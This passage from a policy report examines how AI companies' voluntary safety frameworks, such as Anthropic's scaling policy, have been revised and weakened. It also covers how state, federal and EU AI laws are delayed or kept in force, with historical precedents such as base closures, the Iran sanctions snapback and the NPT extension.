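| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 9 months | Narrower protection against theft by insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 5 weeks | Complete rewrite; end of the promise to pause regardless of competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 4 weeks | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 4 weeks | More power for Anthropic's trust over outside reviews |
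| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 6 weeks | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Still current on 2 December | Research threshold revised again; fewer staff see complete risk reports |

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause before dropping it. In 2023 it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safeguards fell behind. In version 2.0 of its safety framework, it promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", and let two executives approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic's own account of the revision does not mention this change, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how companies edit their safety frameworks. However, up to version 3.0, Anthropic still promised to pause the training of certain highly capable models until it had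 secured them against theft.

Version 2.0 also gave Anthropic more time between tests. The company admitted that it had finished its latest round three days after the old three-month deadline, and said the short interval had encouraged rushed work. That may be right, but Anthropic had the power to extend the deadline it had missed. In May 2025, the same month it first applied its third safety level's safeguards to its models, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by that level's security standard. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

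The promise to pause regardless of competitors lasted 29 months, about twice as long as Biden's AI order. Version 3.0 replaced it with promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
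- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own are at least as good.

Anthropic decides for itself whether either situation exists and when to change the policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors but cannot veto changes to the policy. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it need not give advance notice.

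### The case for dropping the promise

Anthropic (2026) had hoped that a model's reaching a dangerous level would persuade governments and other companies to act. One of the three main reasons it gave for the rewrite was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had reached that level. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

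Anthropic also said that governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than safety. It thought a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the highest levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

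These reasons rest on the argument that if one developer pauses and the others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to meet easily, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

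Critics could reply that a promise to pause matters most when there is competition, because a company with no close rivals has less reason to rush. Anthropic now promises to delay if it is far ahead or if its rivals are careful, but not if careless rivals are close behind. It would answer that pausing then could give those rivals the lead. Neither claim has really been tested, and Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Even if Anthropic is right about the effects of a pause, its promise lasted only as long as it expected to be able to keep it without giving up too much. It met the requirements of the third level, which it found manageable, and rewrote the policy before it had to meet the higher ones.

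Other companies have loosened similar promises. Zhu records that in 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. Google DeepMind began to consider how risky its models were relative to competitors' when making release decisions. In 2026 Meta changed its rule for models in its "high" risk category from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". When companies' rules depend on what competitors do, a single careless release could give several of them grounds to relax their safeguards at once.

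### Promises to report

Anthropic's current policy requires it to explain itself more than to stop. Every three to six months, it must publish a risk report on all its publicly available models and some it uses only internally. Each report must describe the evidence of what the models can do, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic may withhold parts of a report but must disclose that it has done so. If it finds that an internal model poses much greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

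The reports also help outsiders notice changes. Anthropic must report important departures from the safeguards it described last time, and any goals it missed. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on how the policy changed since the previous report.

Anthropic sets out the goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls them public goals rather than "hard commitments", and promises only to "strive to avoid" lowering a goal because it has fallen short. It has met at least some of them so far. By January 2027, it aimed to build an internal system that was at least as good as the outsiders it pays at finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished the system in October 2026. The company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development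 by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

The new system had its first serious test on 10 November, when Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. The threshold is, roughly, whether AI is helping capabilities to improve twice as fast as they otherwise would. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found the disclosure in an amended share prospectus, but no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

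Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to pause. At this stage, the company plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, pursue ambitious security research, and test its models' behaviour systematically. At least one outside expert must review what it reports about this work. These safeguards could be valuable, and some of them are more specific than anything in the 2023 policy. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry at this threshold, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

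Outside review had already proved useful. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the August risk report with access to a private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private report, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

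Readers can't fully check this judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The concern is legitimate, since speeding up competitors would make the problem worse. But the public is left relying on a reviewer that had to submit its text to the company under review.

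Anthropic had also changed the threshold in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, a week before the date that METR examined. It clarified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI tools were making that progress much faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic announced the change and explained that the threshold had been hard to define. The change may well have been sensible, and Anthropic later decided that it had met the revised threshold anyway. Still, a company that can revise a threshold as it gets close to meeting it has much more freedom than one whose threshold is set by statute.

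### How many changes do companies announce?

In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. They warned that an outsider can't tell whether a company is adapting its framework or weakening it without a list of changes. They listed the changes at two companies that had revised their frameworks. One of them, Google DeepMind, had defined one threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its 2020–2024 rate. In the next version it removed the number and referred only to "historical rates".

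Zhu measured how often companies disclose such changes. He collected every available public version of the twelve companies' frameworks, then compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies. He traced 710 commitments across these pairs, counting any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether firmly ("must") or loosely ("may"). He classed a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would disclose or what would happen as a result.

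For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, without comparing the two versions. He sorted the changes into three groups:

- Announced: the reader would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction.
- Partly announced: the account named the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not how it had changed.
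- Silent: the account did not identify the change at all.

His strict measure counts partly announced changes as silent, and his lenient measure does not. Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 shows how they work. Zhu traced 69 commitments from the old version. Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 of them to another document or to its recommendations, strengthened four and left nine materially unchanged. It also added 26 new ones, which makes 86 material changes. Of these, it announced 28, partly announced 31 and left 27 silent:

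Strict rate: (27 + 31) / 86 = 67%

Lenient rate: 27 / 86 = 31%

Anthropic publicly explained the rewrite in about 14,000 words, including at length why it was dropping the promise to pause, which was the most important change. But it did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, so people could read the long explanation and remain unaware of this smaller change.

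Companies published some account of their revisions for eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict measure and 30% on the lenient one. The other four pairs were from xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions, so Zhu left it out of both rates. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the rates to 71% and 43%.

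The best remedy was a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest. Zhu examined one of the five revisions and found that its redline marked every material change, of which there were also five. Without the redline, two of those changes would have counted as silent under the strict measure.

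### Are companies mostly weakening their promises?

Of the 306 material changes that companies made to existing commitments, 75% weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. This figure leaves out 173 commitments that companies added, so it does not measure how much the frameworks weakened overall. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share of weakening changes would fall to 48%, but that would be too generous because a new commitment can be vague or trivial. The 75% figure also includes changes that made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%.

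Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if changes within the same document were independent, which they probably aren't. On the lenient measure, the rates were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore more likely to describe a weakening vaguely than a strengthening, but not much more likely to leave it out altogether. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" the definitions from which it had removed the number.

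The rates are less certain than they look. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round of coding, and several versions of Claude then independently checked the codes. Zhu was the only human who coded the changes, which he considers the study's most important limitation. A human check would be especially useful because Anthropic is one of the companies he studied. The models' codes differed fairly often from his final codes on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. When he re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate is safer to rely on.

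The strict rate also depends on how finely a document is divided. It fell to 49% when Zhu counted sections instead of individual commitments. He also weights every change equally, so dropping a promise to pause counts the same as changing a timetable for meetings. His figures are good evidence that a company's own summary is a poor guide to what it has changed, but we can't tell from them how much safety was lost or whether anyone meant to conceal it.

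Microsoft's revision shows that a company can publish a list of changes and still disclose little. The list had six items and covered 21 material changes, but Zhu judged that a reader could fully identify only three of them. California has required large developers to publish and justify major changes since January 2026, but the strict rate was 60% for revisions before that date and 67% for those after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect.

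### The accord of September 2026

The White House returned to voluntary commitments on 29 September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company, xAI, signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". All of them except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls the approach self-regulatory. A company that breaks such a promise risks bad publicity and the president's anger, but not a penalty in court.

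Officials from the president's AI task force later met the six companies, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. They are also due to set minimum standards for AI oversight by 31 January 2027, a date Sputnik attributes to the White House in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

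These deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise and publicly verifiable. Whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date is a much clearer question than whether it has done enough to protect its model weights. The accord also applies to a smaller group of companies, nearly all of which develop advanced models, so its terms should fit them better.

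The White House has not published an expiry date for the accord or a procedure for leaving it, and a voluntary promise needs neither. A signatory could withdraw openly, or stay in and do less. The auditors are the closest thing to a monitor, but the companies will choose and pay them, and the audits' value to the public will depend on whether the auditors publish their findings. Anthropic's own policy is stricter about who can serve as an outside reviewer, since it bars anyone with a financial interest in the company and requires the trust to approve reviewers.

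The task force can press a company that misses a deadline, but only while the president wants it to. A later administration could lose interest without formally ending anything, and the companies would then decide how much of the work to continue. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force when the companies signed it.

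## Do AI laws hold once they are passed?

California's SB 53 turned part of what AI companies had promised voluntarily into a legal duty. It became law in September 2025, took effect in January 2026 and mainly covers "large frontier developers", which are companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Each of them must write, publish and comply with a safety framework that describes how it deals with catastrophic risk (State of California, *California SB 53*, 2025). Catastrophic risk means the risk that a model contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

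### What SB 53 adds to a promise

Before SB 53, a company could abandon, ignore or weaken its safety framework. The law forbids abandoning or ignoring it, but not weakening it. California's attorney general can sue a company that publishes no framework or breaks its own for up to $1 million per violation. A company can't remove this duty on its own, because repeal requires a majority of each chamber and the governor to agree, or 63 people if every seat is filled. That is far fewer than the 279 needed for a federal law, partly because California has no filibuster.

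A company can still decide on its own to weaken its framework. It must publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification, but nobody has to accept it. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the company defines dangerous capabilities and protects its model weights. It doesn't set the danger thresholds or require a company to pause when a model crosses one. In February 2026, when the law was already in force, Anthropic was therefore able to drop its promise to pause. Zhu points out that companies also don't have to list what they changed.

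SB 53 may even discourage strong promises, because a company that promises little has little to breach. A company can limit its legal risk by keeping the binding document separate from the more ambitious one. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the framework's wording on updates closely follows the California law. Zhu found that the framework listed the changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three texts, so readers can't check the listed changes. SB 53 doesn't require companies to keep old versions online.

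The law's other duties are firmer because a company can't change them by revising its framework. A company must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities.

The fines are small for companies of this size. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large. Lawmakers cut it from $10 million before passing the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. An earlier draft also required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. The 2030 date was meant to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

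### New York and Illinois

New York replaced its AI law before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after legislators had agreed to change it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It repeals the first and closely follows California's law.

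Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The law requires the outside audits that California had dropped. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither of the other two states requires them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
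| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Must the company follow its own framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Expiry date | None for the safety duties | None apparent | None for the safety duties |

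The New York fines come from a later State Senate bill that restates the penalty section. None of the ten section titles in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* refers to an expiry date.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* prohibits a company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and prohibits fees that depend on the audit's result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. This should make it harder for a company to break its framework quietly. But the auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the framework is strict enough, so a company could pass by weakening its framework and then following it.

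From January 2027, Illinois also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which the developer must renew every year. If the developer does nothing, its permission to operate lapses and the safeguard stays in force. Little is at stake for now, because the statement mostly covers owners and contact details. The penalty for operating without a current statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees.

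State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). To escape all three laws, a company would have to give up its customers in those states, persuade three legislatures to change the laws, or persuade Congress to override them.

### A start date is also a default

A law that takes effect later also has a default, which is that its duties begin on the set date if nobody acts. Anyone who wants a delay has to get it passed before then.

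The European Union's AI Act became law on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Its most detailed requirements, which include rules on data, documentation and human oversight, are for high-risk systems such as hiring software and AI built into medical devices. These requirements were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in regulated products. To postpone them, the European Commission had to propose an amendment, and both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had to pass it before the first of those dates.

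Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) reports that companies had complained repeatedly about compliance costs and late technical standards. The European Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) explains that the standards were missing and that member states had been slow to choose the authorities that would enforce the Act. It also calls the amendments "technical in nature" and gives this as a reason for not preparing a full impact assessment. The amendments were technical in the same sense as Britain's decision to stop its EU laws expiring, in that they mostly kept the text of the duties but changed when anyone had to obey them.

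The European Parliament and Council agreed on the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) in May 2026 and completed it on 8 July, 25 days before the duties were due to start. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products, delays of sixteen and twelve months. The Commission had wanted the duties to begin when standards or other guidance became available, with those dates as the latest possible start. The final text has only the fixed dates, so late standards can't postpone the duties again unless lawmakers vote for another delay.

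Some effects of the delay will last after the duties begin. The high-risk rules generally don't apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, selling one unit before then extends this exemption to every other unit of the same type and model. A company that first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling unchanged copies to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original date, the tool would have had to meet them from its first sale. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption in August 2030.

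Other parts of the Act stayed on schedule. Its original bans and its rules for general-purpose models already applied. New systems that generate text, images, audio or video had to mark their output as artificial from 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to do so.

Lawmakers also used the amendment to make the Act stricter in some ways and weaker in others. They banned AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and the ban took effect on 2 December. They kept a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to remove, but simplified it. Companies that once had to ensure their staff understood AI well enough now only have to take measures to support such learning.

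The default favoured people who wanted the high-risk duties to start on time, but they still lost. Had the duties started on time, they would have applied without standards and, in some countries, without an authority to enforce them. By falling behind on this work, public bodies had made the default unattractive, whether or not any of them wanted a delay.

### Weakening a law without repealing it

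A standing AI law can lose force in several ways while remaining on the books, and each has already happened or begun:

- Delay. Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024, due to start on 1 February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators tried to rewrite it, could not agree, and moved the start to 30 June 2026 instead. Postponing a law is often easier than amending it because people who disagree about what it should contain can all accept more time.
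- Missing standards. A company that follows the EU's official technical standards benefits from a presumption that it has complied with the AI Act. Without them, it has to work out for itself what a requirement such as adequate human oversight means, and regulators have no agreed measure to judge it by.
- Thin enforcement. By November 2025, some EU countries were late in naming the authorities that would police the Act. The European Commission also estimated that its own AI Office would need 53 full-time staff for its new tasks, of whom it could move only 15 from other work. The final amendment urges the Commission to provide enough staff but leaves the budget for later.
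- Missing money. SB 53 also planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but that section has no effect until the legislature funds it. Here the default is that nothing starts.
- Federal pressure. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports.

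A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law was invalid. The threat of a lawsuit didn't stop New York, where Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the president's order, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Congress, however, can override state laws.

### Who gains when an override expires?

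In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would override some state AI laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Trahan's office said in a document that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and overriding it.

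In exchange, the bill would require large developers nationwide to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its safety rules. State attorneys general could help enforce them. This would probably be an improvement for people in states without a frontier safety law. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the override a "generational mistake" because it would turn the current minimum of state protection into a federal maximum.

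The three-year limit would put the burden of action on companies that preferred a single national rule, because the state laws would return unless Congress extended the override. SB 53 does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law", which suggests that its duties would resume when the override ended, without a new vote in California. Roll Call mentions an end date only for the override, so the federal duties might continue, and developers would then have to obey both sets of rules.

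Supporters of the state laws can't count on this, however. In 1998, Congress barred most new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Congress could do the same with an AI override, since developers have the money to lobby at each deadline and an extension could be attached to a spending bill. Even if the override expired, the state laws could be less effective than before, because states would have had little reason to update rules they couldn't enforce or to keep the staff who had enforced them. The federal chemical security program lost staff after its rules lapsed.

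SB 53 contains a safer way to fit state and federal rules together. California's Office of Emergency Services may let a company meet the state's incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule. If the federal rule stops qualifying, the office must withdraw that option, and the state duty applies again. Illinois has a similar system, but accepts a federal regime only if it also requires independent audits. In both states, a company is always subject to either the state or the federal rules, and a weaker federal rule can't replace the state's.

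### Should AI laws expire?

The argument for putting expiry dates on AI laws is that the technology changes faster than legislatures do. All three state laws define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and a figure chosen in 2025 may cover the wrong models by 2030. If 10^26 calculations becomes routine, for example, the laws will cover models that nobody worries about. An expiry date would force legislators to review the figure.

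Utah's AI Policy Act of 2024 created an office to study AI regulation and required some businesses to tell people when they were dealing with AI. The law was due to expire on 1 May 2025, a year after it took effect. The deadline prompted a review, and before that date legislators extended the law to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty. This was an easy case, though, because the office can also agree to relax rules temporarily for companies testing AI products, which gave businesses a reason to want the law renewed. A law that mainly restrains AI developers would have less support from them.

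Legislators have also been quick to change AI laws that have no expiry date. New York replaced its law about three months after the governor signed it, Colorado postponed its law after fifteen months, and the EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it came into force. The worry that permanent AI laws will be hard to change therefore looks weak outside Congress. It is more serious for a permanent federal law, because fixing a bad threshold would usually require 60 votes in the Senate.

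A duty to review the law can deal with outdated rules without risking the useful ones. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's main definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Illinois will publish yearly recommendations from 2029. The recommendations are not binding, so old definitions will remain if the legislature ignores them. This is a weakness, but with an expiry date, the whole law would lapse if the legislature did nothing. For a rule against rare disasters, an outdated definition is usually the smaller risk, because incident reporting and whistleblower protections still work for the companies the definition covers.

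Some regulators can update the rules themselves. One New York State Senate bill would have a state office review its AI safety regulations every year and revise them where necessary. The EU already lets the Commission amend parts of the AI Act, including the thresholds that decide which general-purpose models face extra duties. An amendment takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission's power to make these amendments renews automatically every five years unless either body opposes the renewal.

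Under this arrangement, both the rules and the power to update them continue if nobody acts. But a regulator can use such a power to loosen rules as well as tighten them. The July amendment gave the Commission a new power to limit some high-risk requirements where it finds that other product-safety laws protect people equally well. That power also renews automatically, so anyone who thinks the Commission has misjudged a product's safety will need to persuade Parliament or the Council to object in time.

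## Can a safeguard be designed to survive neglect?

The European Commission keeps its power to amend parts of the AI Act unless Parliament or the Council objects. Governments have used the same approach, in which something happens unless somebody stops it, to close military bases and restore sanctions. They have also removed renewal dates, let officials stay past the end of their terms, and funded agencies without yearly votes. These devices address different failures, so a safeguard with only one of them can still fail in another way.

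### Closing bases by default

In 1977 Congress required the Defense Department to complete long assessments before closing a large military base, and opponents could challenge those assessments in court. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* (2019), the law effectively stopped the department from closing any sizeable base in the United States. Members of Congress could agree that the country had too many bases and still fight to keep their local base open.

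Congress found a way round this in 1988 and used it again, with changes, in 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. In the later rounds, the defense secretary proposed a list of bases to close or shrink. An independent commission held hearings and could change the list before sending it to the president, who had to accept all of it or send it back. Once the president passed the list to Congress, the closures went ahead unless Congress rejected the entire list within 45 days.

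Congress never did. The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) records one floor vote in each round:

| Round | Chamber | Votes to reject the list | Votes to let it stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 (vote in 1989) | House | 43 | 381 |
| 1991 | House | 60 | 364 |
| 1993 | Senate | 12 | 83 |
| 1995 | House | 75 | 343 |
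| 2005 | House | 85 | 324 |

Despite these margins, Congress might not have passed the closures as an ordinary bill. Members could have offered amendments to save particular bases and traded votes. The special rules for rejecting a list banned amendments, so a member with a threatened base had to persuade colleagues whose own bases were safe to reject the whole list. Some members may also have voted to reject the list only to please their voters, knowing the vote would fail.

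The rules did guarantee that Congress could consider a measure to reject the list. A committee that failed to act on the measure within 20 days lost control of it, and nobody could filibuster it. But a president who had just approved the list would probably have vetoed the measure, and Congress would then have needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto.

The process had no such protection. Either chamber can change its own rules for these votes, even though they are written into a statute. In 2005 the House moved the right to call up a rejection vote from ordinary members to the majority leader. The Congressional Research Service (2005) noted that the round would end if the president did not choose the nine commissioners by 15 March. Inaction closed bases during a round, but it has kept them open since the authority for closures expired in 2006. The Defense Department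 asked for another round in six consecutive budgets, for fiscal years 2013 to 2018, and Congress declined each time (Tilghman, 2025, *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process*).

Reversing the vote also doesn't guarantee a good decision. The five rounds of base closures had cost $64.5 billion by 2020, about 50% more than the commissions estimated. The Defense Department says the closures save $12 billion a year, but GAO audited that figure and doubted that the underlying estimates were still valid.

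### How the sanctions on Iran came back

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and in return the UN Security Council would lift its sanctions. But if Iran later broke the deal, Russia or China could veto new sanctions.

The negotiators solved this by reversing the effect of the veto. Under Resolution 2231, any country in the deal could notify the Council that it believed another was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it didn't, the old sanctions would return, in what diplomats call the snapback. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could therefore veto that resolution.

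*Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) breaks this kind of clause into three parts: who can trigger it, what standard they must apply, and how long it takes to work. Under the Iran deal, a single country could act on its own belief, and the change took 30 days. Galbraith thought this low threshold was worth having because it made agreement possible, but she recommended higher thresholds in most other cases, since one country might act unfairly.

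France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the clause in 2025:

- 28 August: the three countries notified the Council.
- 19 September: a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions.
- 26 September: a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal's terms by six months failed by the same margin.
- 27 September: the 30 days ended and the sanctions returned.

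The reversed vote probably decided the outcome. The nine countries that opposed relief would have been just enough to pass new sanctions, but Russia and China could have vetoed them. Resolution 2231 was itself due to expire on 18 October 2025, so the three countries would have been too late if they had waited until late September to notify the Council.

Iran, Russia and China say the snapback was invalid. According to the UN Secretary-General's *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025), they argued that the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal and had not completed its procedure for settling disputes. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed it. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* also reports Britain's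 argument that the resolution required only a notification from one participant.

The resolution's wording favours the Europeans, since the only test is what the notifying country believes. The complaint about the dispute procedure is stronger, because the deal required countries to use it before going to the Council, and they disagree about whether the 2020 attempt counted. No court has automatic authority to decide, so Russia and China maintain that the whole resolution expired on 18 October 2025, while the United States and the Europeans treat the sanctions as binding on everyone. The sanctions could return without a vote, but countries still have to enforce them.

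The snapback also revived a panel of experts to report on violations, but the panel could not begin work unless the Council acted. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council had to agree unanimously on the panel's members and for a year could not. On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although eleven members voted for it. The negotiators had protected the sanctions but not the panel meant to monitor them. The sanctions remain in force, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), but the panel never had any members.

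### Removing the renewal date

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a 25-year term. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. In 1995 the members had to decide, by majority, whether to make the treaty permanent or extend it for a fixed period.

The official record of the NPT Review and Extension Conference (1995) shows that a majority already favoured a permanent treaty. But a divided vote would have left many members feeling that the others had imposed the result on them. Supporters therefore offered three things in exchange for agreement without a vote: principles on disarmament, a stronger process for reviewing the treaty every five years, and a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in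 1995*, the members could not have avoided a vote without addressing the Middle East.

Rauf and Johnson describe the decisions as "interlinked but not conditional", while Iran's ambassador called the result a "conditional indefinite extension", according to the Acronym Institute. In practice Rauf and Johnson were right, because nothing in the package ends the treaty if the nuclear powers break their commitments. By giving up the expiry date, the countries without nuclear weapons also gave up their best chance to demand a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, which still does not exist.

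The treaty has since stayed in force despite deadlocked review conferences in 2015, 2022 and 2026, the last over Iran (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). It might have survived with an expiry date too, since renewal needed only a majority, whereas review conferences try to reach consensus. A review duty without an expiry date is safer for the treaty, but it also means that countries face few consequences for causing a review to fail.

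Permanence doesn't keep every member in, either. A country can leave on three months' notice, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003.

### Keeping a body staffed and paid

Some statutes let board members stay after their terms end until somebody replaces them. This keeps a board from slowly losing its quorum when a president or the Senate neglects appointments. Ellen Weintraub, the Democrat whom President Trump dismissed from the Federal Election Commission in 2025, had stayed nearly eighteen years past the end of her term. Members of the Merit Systems Protection Board can stay only one extra year, which is why its last remaining member had to leave in 2019.

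Letting members stay after their terms expire doesn't help if they resign or the president fires them. It also reduces the pressure to appoint anyone new, so a board can end up with members no current politician chose.

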